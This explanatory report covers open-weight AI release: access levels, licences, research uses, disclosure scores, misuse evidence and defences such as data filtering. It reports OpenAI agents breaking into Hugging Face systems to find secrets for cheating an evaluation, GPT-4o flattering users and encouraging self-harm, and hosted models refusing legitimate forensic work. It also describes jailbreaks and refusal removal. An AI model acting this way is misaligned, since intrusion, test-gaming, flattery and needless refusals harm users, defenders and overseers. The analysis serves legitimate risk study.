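# Releasing AI model weights: who receives them, which countries are excluded, and how developers disclose the recipients

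## What model weights are and what it means to hand them over

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model remotely. Others give copies to outsiders, whether a few approved laboratories or anyone with an internet connection. A developer cannot take a copy back, so most of its control over who uses the model comes from decisions it makes before the transfer. It decides who may receive the weights, which countries and companies the terms exclude, and how much of this to tell the public.

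### What the file contains

A language model breaks text into short units called tokens, turns them into numbers and passes those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes them as the numerical parameters that determine what output a model gives for a given input. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on a huge number of examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time so that the outputs move closer to the goal. The finished file contains tables of numbers, with no facts or rules that a person could read.

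The size of the file depends on how many weights it holds and how precisely each one is stored. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral published in October 2026, has one trillion weights, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon's Ergo, announced that December, has 1.1 trillion, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Ergo comes in three versions, which take up 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1.17 terabytes at 8 bits and 626 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, which engineers call quantization, makes a model cheaper to store and run but can reduce the quality of its output.

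To run a model, a holder of the weights also needs a description of its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect), the vocabulary that converts text into tokens, and a program that carries out the calculation. These are small files, and developers usually publish them alongside the weights. The licence for Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, covers configuration files and code as well as the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the model's page on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the commands for running it with publicly available programs such as vLLM and SGLang.

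Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing by comparison. The files for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). They fit on an ordinary external hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about three and a half hours. Customising a model also typically takes far less knowledge and computing power than training a new one, according to NTIA, which expects the gap to widen.

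### Levels of access

Bengio and colleagues place the ways of sharing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The table below adapts that scale and adds a level for selected recipients. NTIA's example of this arrangement is vetted researchers who receive weights that the general public does not.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | Google's Flamingo |
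| Hosted access | Use through an app or programming interface, while the weights stay on the provider's servers | Midjourney v7, Anthropic's Claude 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Weights for selected recipients | A copy, once the developer has approved the recipient | Meta's first LLaMA, for which researchers filled in an application form in 2023 |
| Public download, restrictive terms | A copy for anyone, under a licence that limits some users or uses | Meta's Llama 4, Kimi K3 |
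| Public download, permissive licence | A copy for anyone, with wide freedom to change and reuse it | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights with data and code | A copy, plus material for studying or repeating the training | BLOOM, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |

Hosted access takes several forms. Chatbot users can only type requests, while software companies can use the programming interface to build the same model into their own products. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. In all these cases, the provider can update safety filters, monitor how people use the model, close an account or shut the whole system down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the provider loses all of these options once the public can download the weights.

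A developer loses much of its technical control when the first approved outsider receives a file that runs without the developer, one step before the public download where Zhang draws the critical line. The control it keeps at that stage is mostly legal and social, since it knows who the recipients are and can hold them to an agreement.

The bottom rows of the table are not strictly ordered either. BigScience, a research collaboration, released BLOOM with its data and code, but the licence restricts what people may do with it. DeepSeek R1 came without its training data, but under a licence that, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), allows free reproduction and broad reuse. Which is more open depends on whether one cares more about the materials or the permissions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open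 Foundation Models*, therefore ask separately who can have each component and for what purposes. Access can also change over time. In a staged release, the developer widens it step by step so that researchers have time to find problems before the next stage begins.

### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, even if nothing else is released with them. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", a software term meaning that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code under a licence with few conditions. The term fits open-weight models only loosely, because weights are the product of training and don't include the code and data that produced them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without that code and data. Because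 they can still change how the model behaves, the paper treats the weights as the most important component for governance.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the description of training data that this definition requires. Some releases are fuller, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nvidia released data and code with the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

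Open source differs from open weight in licence terms as well as data. The Initiative's ten criteria, which Mozilla lists, rule out discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. A licence that bars users in a particular country therefore cannot count as open source, even if the file circulates freely. Moonshot AI observes this distinction. Its licence sets special conditions for large cloud businesses, and Willison credits the company for consistently writing "open weight".

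Researchers who study the effects of release tend to define openness more broadly. Kapoor and colleagues call a foundation model (a large model that others adapt to many tasks) open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer restricts what it may be used for or who may use it, for instance by age. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, also allows limits on recipients if those limits are transparent.

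### What changes when the weights leave

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, local use, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor use. Zhang still relied on the same list in 2026.

Weights can reach more people than the developer intended, because restrictions on users are hard to verify or enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite the first LLaMA, whose weights were meant for some people but became, in effect, available to the public. Many people who could download weights still can't use them because they lack the expertise or can't afford the computing.

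Someone who holds the weights can customise the model by fine-tuning it, quantizing it, pruning it by removing weights that contribute little, or merging it with another model. Some providers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but their customers work within limits that the provider sets. A person with the weights has no such limits and can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Local use appeals to organisations such as hospitals and banks, which can run the model on their own machines and process confidential records without sending them to the developer.

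Of the five, the inability to rescind access holds most firmly. A developer can ask a site such as Hugging Face to take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues regard removal as a significant barrier for casual misusers. But removal doesn't affect copies that people have already saved and can pass on. Some releases have no central site to ask. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral distributed through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another.

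A developer may still be able to monitor some uses of a model after handing over its weights. A holder may run the model on its own hardware, on general-purpose machines rented from a cloud company, or through a service that specialises in hosting models. The developer doesn't see the requests by default in any of these cases. But a specialised host knows which models it runs, and Kapoor and colleagues allow that a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. How much this helps depends partly on the size of the model, since NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where the developer has a company to approach.

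### Obtaining, being permitted to use, and being able to run

The word "open" does not distinguish between who can obtain the file, who may lawfully use it, and who has the hardware to run it. For Kimi K3, these three groups differ widely.

Moonshot AI put the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026, and anyone who can reach the site and has enough disk space can download them.

K3's licence grants rights free of charge to "any person", but it sets conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to running models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before it uses K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The blog Interconnected called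 the $20 million threshold for a separate agreement "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. These platforms can download K3 in an afternoon and have the machines to run it, but they may not sell access to it without Moonshot AI's agreement.

Hardware is the biggest limit on who can run a model from its weights. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's paper on its model of the same name, reports 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. That makes 1.4 terabytes, though the published files are somewhat larger, presumably because parts of the model use more bits. K3 uses only 104 billion weights for each token, choosing 16 of 896 groups of weights called experts. This reduces calculation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different experts and a fast system therefore keeps all of them loaded.

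Running a model also takes memory for the text it is working on. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total at around 20% more than the model itself takes up, or between 1.7 and 1.9 terabytes for K3. It prices the Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, at about $32,000. By these estimates, K3 needs twelve to fourteen H200s, which would cost roughly $380,000 to $450,000 for the chips alone. This is a rough minimum. Long documents need more working memory, and Thunder Compute, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators (chips of this kind) for serving K3 to customers.

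Other open-weight models need much less hardware. Solaiman and colleagues mention a version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion weights that runs on a personal computer. People who can't afford the chips to run K3 can still rent machines or pay someone else who holds the weights. According to Willison, seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release. Their customers have hosted access, which means they can use the model without receiving the weights or having to deal with Moonshot AI.

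A developer can therefore try to keep a model out of a country by blocking the download or withholding permission in the licence, and a government can try by restricting the sale of the chips needed to run it. One of these measures can work while the others fail, so a company with no right to use a model may still have both the file and the hardware.

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version in February to the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Bengio and colleagues count the gpt-oss models of August 2025 as OpenAI's first open-weight release since then. Developers still differ on whether to release weights. In the ranking that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Companies that publish weights now include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, Mistral in France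 and Amazon in the United States.

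## What outsiders can check when they hold the weights

When a developer publishes weights, outsiders can study the model without relying on the developer's account of it. Hosted access lets anyone send a model requests and record the answers, which is enough for a good deal of research. A researcher who holds the weights can also see how the model computes an answer, change the computation, and keep the same version until the work is finished.

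### What full access permits

As a model processes text, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. A hosted service normally returns only the final text, but someone who runs the weights can record the intermediate numbers, called activations, or alter them to see how the answer changes. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several studies that depended on this access. One team reverse-engineered the feed-forward layers, a main building block of language models, to work out how a model arrives at its predictions. Researchers in Singapore looked for the layers that mattered most for safety in Llama-2 and Mistral models, then edited those layers. The edited models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals,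 and still handled harmless prompts well.

Full access also allows researchers to compute gradients, which measure how much a result would change if one of the numbers behind it changed slightly. If L is the model's error on an example and w is one weight, the training program uses the gradient ∂L/∂w to decide which way to adjust w. A researcher can instead compute ∂L/∂x, where x is the input, to find small changes to an image or a sentence that push the model towards a chosen answer. People who see only a model's answers must find such changes by trial and error. In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, researchers made images that controlled the output of an image-reading model more than 80% of the time. One of their attacks broke the model's safety guardrails, and another extracted information from the text it was working on.

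Miller and colleagues examined OpenAI's fine-tuning service for its closed models. The service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, let customers adjust a few settings, and reported only summary figures on error and accuracy. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton invented a simpler way of rewarding a model during training, which they could not have tested through that service because it required changing the training procedure itself. They tried the method on two open models and found that it outperformed other approaches. A team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on a chemistry dataset it had built, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

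Once a provider withdraws a version of a hosted model, outsiders can also no longer repeat the experiments that used it. One group tested the mathematical ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 through OpenAI's website and could not find out which version it was using. Downloaded weights stay the same until their holder changes them, so researchers can compare techniques on the same model. One team devised a way to compress the data that a model stores about earlier text, and compared it with rival methods that had also been demonstrated on open models. If the underlying models had changed between tests, the team could not have told whether a difference in results came from the technique or the model.

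Anyone who holds the weights can test them on their own machines without telling the developer, although the licence still applies. Miller and colleagues describe a study in which researchers altered individual layers and found that even minor edits to a specific layer could produce unaligned answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. A developer might not want that result published, and a hosted provider could have refused the access the study required. The CSET report sorts papers by what researchers did with a model and does not show whether they asked the developer first, so it is hard to tell how often this freedom decides whether a study happens.

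### How researchers use open models

To find out what researchers do with weights, Miller and colleagues chose eight families of open models released between 2019 and 2024, from GPT-2 to Llama-3. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned it in the title or abstract. They reviewed 557 papers and found 258 that needed the weights in some way, of which 242 remained after removing duplicates. They classified each paper by how it used the model and kept only uses they could support with a quotation from the paper.

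Researchers fine-tuned models in 67% of these papers, examined their internals in 27%, compressed them in 27%, and modified them in other ways in 16%. In about 8% they continued a model's general training on large datasets, in another 8% they combined models or parts of them, and in three papers they measured how models ran on different hardware. A paper could count under several headings. The team also found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of them prompted the models. The team needed a separate, targeted search to find eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's interface.

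Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the percentages show what researchers do when they need the weights, but not how often they need them. Most of the work was also more about adapting models than checking them. Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 used new data, typically to improve the model's knowledge or performance. The models were mostly small, with between 7 and 70 billion weights, while the most capable ones were closed. A discovery about the internals of Llama-2 may not hold for a much larger closed model.

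Dunivin (2026) measured how often scientists choose open-weight models in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles for model names, then used trained classifiers to separate papers that had used a model from those that only mentioned one. Another classifier removed statements disclosing AI help with writing or other routine work, leaving 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin divided these into papers that used a single family of models and papers that used several. Researchers who compare many models tend to include open ones for completeness, so the single-family papers are better evidence of what researchers prefer.

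In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of papers that used a single model family chose an open-weight one, and 87.2% of papers that used several families included at least one open-weight family. OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% of single-family papers in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Chinese developers made 60.5% of the open-weight models chosen for single-family papers, and Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for half of the open-weight choices. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6%.

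Dunivin doubts that a growing commitment to open science explains the rise. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. If researchers at Chinese institutions valued openness for its own sake, they would probably also use Llama and Mistral more often than other researchers do. Price, performance in Chinese and what colleagues already use could all explain the pattern, and Dunivin cannot separate their effects. The data also have a large gap, because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the single-family papers that used Qwen in 2026.

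Some scientists may have used Qwen through a hosted service, so the share of papers whose authors ran the weights themselves is probably lower than 44.0%. Still, scientists have shifted towards Chinese models so quickly that the CSET sample, in which Qwen accounts for only 17 of the 258 papers, is out of date. The shift also means that scientists increasingly work with models whose developers publish little about how they made them.

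### What the weights leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics from training data to who has access to the model. The average score was about 41. Five of the companies had published the weights of their flagship model. Of these, IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. (Another passage of the paper gives 82.5 and 25.3 for the same groups, but IBM's 95 and AI21's 66 fit the first pair.) Writer, an American company that keeps its weights closed, scored 72.

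The table shows the share of indicators that each of these companies satisfied on topics that matter to someone trying to check a model.

| Topic | IBM | AI21 Labs | DeepSeek | Meta | Alibaba | Writer (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| How the company acquired its data | 100% | 92% | 17% | 33% | 17% | 58% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
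| Computing used in training | 100% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 11% | 100% |
| Risks and risk testing | 100% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Safeguards added in training | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Google, Amazon and OpenAI score zero on basic facts such as model size and architecture, while all five open developers do well. This is unsurprising, since nobody can run a model's weights without knowing its architecture. For most other topics, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

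None of the eight model families in the CSET sample came with its original training data, which weakens even the tests that open weights make easy to repeat. None of the thirteen companies disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they used to measure their models' capabilities. Someone can therefore rerun a benchmark on the same weights and get the same score without knowing whether the model was trained on the questions.

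Outsiders who hold the weights can roughly estimate the computing used to train a model if the developer discloses the size of the training data, as DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and IBM all do. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A holder can work out N from the files. The estimate covers only the main training run. IBM estimated the total cost of one Granite model at $10 million, of which the final pretraining run took $2 million. The rest went on data processing, experiments and later stages of training, which an outsider could not reconstruct from the finished weights.

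Anyone with the weights can run new safety tests, but the weights don't show which dangers the developer looked for or what it found. Of the five open developers, only IBM and AI21 evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. IBM was also the only one of the thirteen companies to release code for training the model as well as running it.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company can earn a point for publishing a poor risk evaluation. Part of the split may also come from how much effort companies put into the Index. IBM and AI21 wrote their own reports for it, while Wan and colleagues had to gather information on DeepSeek and Alibaba from public documents. But Meta submitted a report and still scored in the lower group.

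### Open weights in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, investigators used open weights to examine an attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models were responsible and said they had been looking for secret information to help them cheat in an evaluation.

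To reconstruct what the agents had done, Hugging Face needed a model that could read large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests, according to its statement quoted in The Stack. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already started its forensic work with open models when the two companies' security teams made contact.

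Hugging Face needed a model that would accept the material, and it wanted to keep that material in-house. It did not need GLM 5.2's activations or gradients for this. A hosted copy of GLM 5.2 might have done the analysis just as well, but the company would have had to send the attackers' data and its own credentials to another firm. SC Media reports that Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Hugging Face has an interest in giving this advice because its business depends on sharing open models. The advice also assumes that a defender has the hardware and staff to run a large model.

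Security specialists criticized the refusals. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, says in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. But CNA notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting the attacks as defensive work. When a model receives a malicious command, it has little basis for judging whether the sender is investigating a break-in or planning one.

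### Deeper hosted access for vetted evaluators

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, responded to the critics by arguing that American companies should keep their safeguards but let vetted customers past them. Those customers could then use a model for work that is blocked for the public. Similarly, developers could let approved evaluators study a closed model's internals while keeping the weights on their own servers.

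*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for evaluators. Black-box access, the lowest, lets them send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes activations, gradients and custom fine-tuning. Evaluators could request all of these through a special programming interface without receiving the weights.

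Such an arrangement would allow much of the research described above. It could also give evaluators information that people who hold only the open weights lack, including details of the training data and the results of the developer's internal tests. Evaluators can also work before release, when the developer might still hold the model back because of a dangerous finding. Researchers who download published weights usually start after release, when the copies can't be recalled.

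Evaluators get much less than this. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo, a research organisation that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reasons to be cautious. An evaluator with enough detailed probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and a person who can fine-tune the model or study its safety filters may learn how to defeat them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of what evaluators do. They are less confident about some technical tools, such as secure enclaves, which isolate sensitive computation from the rest of a system. These tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on large models.

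Even if a developer gave evaluators generous access, it would still choose the evaluators, set the terms and decide when access ended. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same model version after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat their tests, but this requires the developer to keep the old model running. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them whether or not the developer does this.

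Vetted access would also reach far fewer people. Charnock and colleagues designed their scheme for testing dangerous capabilities, so few of the researchers in the CSET sample would have had reason to apply. Nearly 90% of the sampled papers had authors at academic institutions, and their subjects included skin disease, chest X-rays and Spanish-language text. Some of the work also requires having the weights. Researchers testing how well compressed models ran on two Xiaomi phones had to load the weights onto the phones.

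After the July intrusion, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which The Record says lets members use the company's models without the restrictive safety filters. If Hugging Face had already been a member, it might not have needed GLM 5.2 to get past the refusals. But it would still have had to send the attack data to an outside company, in this case the one whose models had carried out the attack.

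## What holding the weights changes for misuse

A company that hosts a model can act when someone misuses it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported their accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

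### Controls that end with the download

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls that a developer has over a hosted model but loses over each downloaded copy. The table shows the main ones.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The provider can scan requests for signs of abuse | Requests never reach the developer |
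| Rate limits | The provider caps how much each account can use the model | Only the holder's hardware sets a limit |
| Account bans | The provider can shut a user out | The holder needs no account |
| Updated safeguards | A fix reaches every user at once | The holder can ignore the new version |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | The developer can take down its own file, but saved copies still run |

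*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show why it matters whether a developer can withdraw a model. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

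A developer can publish filters alongside the weights to screen requests and answers, but whoever holds the weights can switch the filters off. Refusals are harder to avoid because training builds them into the weights, but holders can remove those too. In a 2026 review of earlier tests, Casper and colleagues estimate that this may take minutes and tens of dollars, even when a model is resistant to such changes.

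People can also get past refusals without changing the weights. In 2026 Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, used prompts alone to make Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6 produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News reports that the work took a week. The account of the model's output comes from Mindgard, which has a commercial interest in such findings. Hosted models have the same weakness, but a provider can watch for such prompts and block them for everyone, while Moonshot AI cannot make people who hold Kimi 2.6's weights install a fix.

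### Marginal risk

A model without refusals adds little danger if a misuser could get the same help elsewhere. Researchers therefore try to estimate a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a step-by-step way to assess this risk. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss provides enough evidence to follow the steps for one threat, although the figures come from different tests and don't together give an estimate of harm.

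The threat is a person with some scientific training who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon. An assessor judges the existing risk by asking how much help this person could get without gpt-oss. According to Zhang's summary of OpenAI's results, other open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's best closed model scored only 1.2 percentage points higher. The top models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

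Some defences already exist. OpenAI can monitor people who use its closed model, but not people who run DeepSeek or Kimi on their own machines. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence, and that check works the same way whichever model, if any, the customer consulted.

The added risk depends heavily on what gpt-oss is compared with. It seems to add little on this test compared with DeepSeek and Kimi, but it might add a great deal compared with a search engine. In a March 2026 study that Zhang describes, novices who could use several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only internet search. OpenAI's own researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, despite the similar score on one test.

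The remaining step is to estimate the cost of defending against any new risk. OpenAI cannot patch the copies other people hold, so defenses have to be applied before release or outside the model. A study described below found that filtering the training data can be cheap for a developer. Other companies and governments, which had no say in the release, would have to pay for wider checks on DNA orders.

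Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound even when each one looks acceptable. Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer that compares its model only with the latest open release could find a low marginal risk every time, while the help available to a misuser keeps growing.

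Open weights also help defenders. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have a financial interest, since several of the signatories publish open models or profit from their use, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

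Zhang also doubts the benefit to defenders. An attacker needs one successful break-in, while a defender has to guard every possible route and may not trust an unreliable AI tool on an important system. Zhang cites early polling of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 after the July break-in supports the companies' case, but Hugging Face was investigating an attack that had already succeeded.

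### What investigators have documented

Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is the clearest evidence of harm they give. Their sources include a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, and academic research from 2025. The evidence is fairly strong about the type of tool offenders use, but they do not trace individual images to particular models or establish who altered the models.

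The evidence on text models is weaker. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 research that identified versions of open-weight models tuned for malicious tasks, and they count thousands more that people have altered to disable safeguards. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also described numerous models of both kinds. CBS News found more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a label people give to models after removing their refusals.

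These counts show how easy such models are to find, but not how often people commit crimes with them. One altered model may be listed several times, in different sizes or formats. Some people also have lawful reasons to want a model that refuses less, such as examining malicious code. A model tuned for crime is better evidence of bad intent, but linking it to an attack would take further evidence, such as records from the attacker's computer.

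Özcan and colleagues write that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. Misuse of local copies is also much harder to observe than misuse of hosted models. Investigators might learn of it only if they caught the user for something else or the user published the results.

Comparing reported incidents is therefore likely to make closed models look worse than they are relative to open ones. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers could learn more about misuse of open models indirectly, by studying abuse of similar hosted models, examining the altered versions that people publish, and sharing incident reports. All of these methods would miss a capable person who works alone and publishes nothing.

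### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Someone who removes a model's refusals gains access only to what the model has learned. If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed tests of this idea.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model received all the data. For the others, they tried to remove documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons. A program kept any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged the rest. More than 90% of documents passed. The strict filter discarded every flagged document. In a weaker version, a small language model reviewed the flagged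 documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. This two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, while their general knowledge and common sense showed no clear decline.

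The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. One of those later protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text soon defeated it, but that training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

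Ten thousand steps is still a modest barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to start such training could probably continue it at little extra cost. They think good data may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover only harmless substitutes for the dangerous knowledge. But the team did not test how much data a misuser would need.

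The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions well when the researchers gave them a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to the filter helped prevent this, but no combination of protections withstood both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the paper can also read it, which may limit how much the model adds. The model may add more for a misuser who can find the paper but can't understand it.

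The models were small and had not been trained as chatbots. They were tested only on answering questions, not on planning an experiment or correcting a failed one, which might be where a misuser most needs help. The researchers also note that a better attack than theirs might recover more.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss, and that developers disclose too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why results differ. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a broad field of science. It has done less to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. Hacking knowledge is also difficult to filter, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

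Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among the priorities for open-weight safety. Some of this agreement rests on the same evidence, since Tse and colleagues cite the O'Brien study. O'Brien and Casper are also the first two authors of the 2026 review, so the review is not an independent check on their experiment.

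### Assessing the risk before release

Since the developer can do so little after release, recent papers on open-weight risk concentrate on what it should do beforehand. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of GLM 5.2. They advise developers to test both the version they plan to publish and the most dangerous version that a capable outsider could make from the weights. The Singapore Consensus also prioritizes testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm.

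Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published tests of deliberate harmful retraining before release. So even if a model refuses every dangerous request in ordinary tests, there may be no published test of what it can do once retraining has removed those refusals.

Developers also have to decide which attackers they are worried about. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that many described possible attackers vaguely or not at all. Magic, a small American developer, was unusually specific. One of the cyber threats it described was a talented attacker at the level of a computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, Nvidia and NAVER described no attackers. Major open-weight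 developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing comparable.

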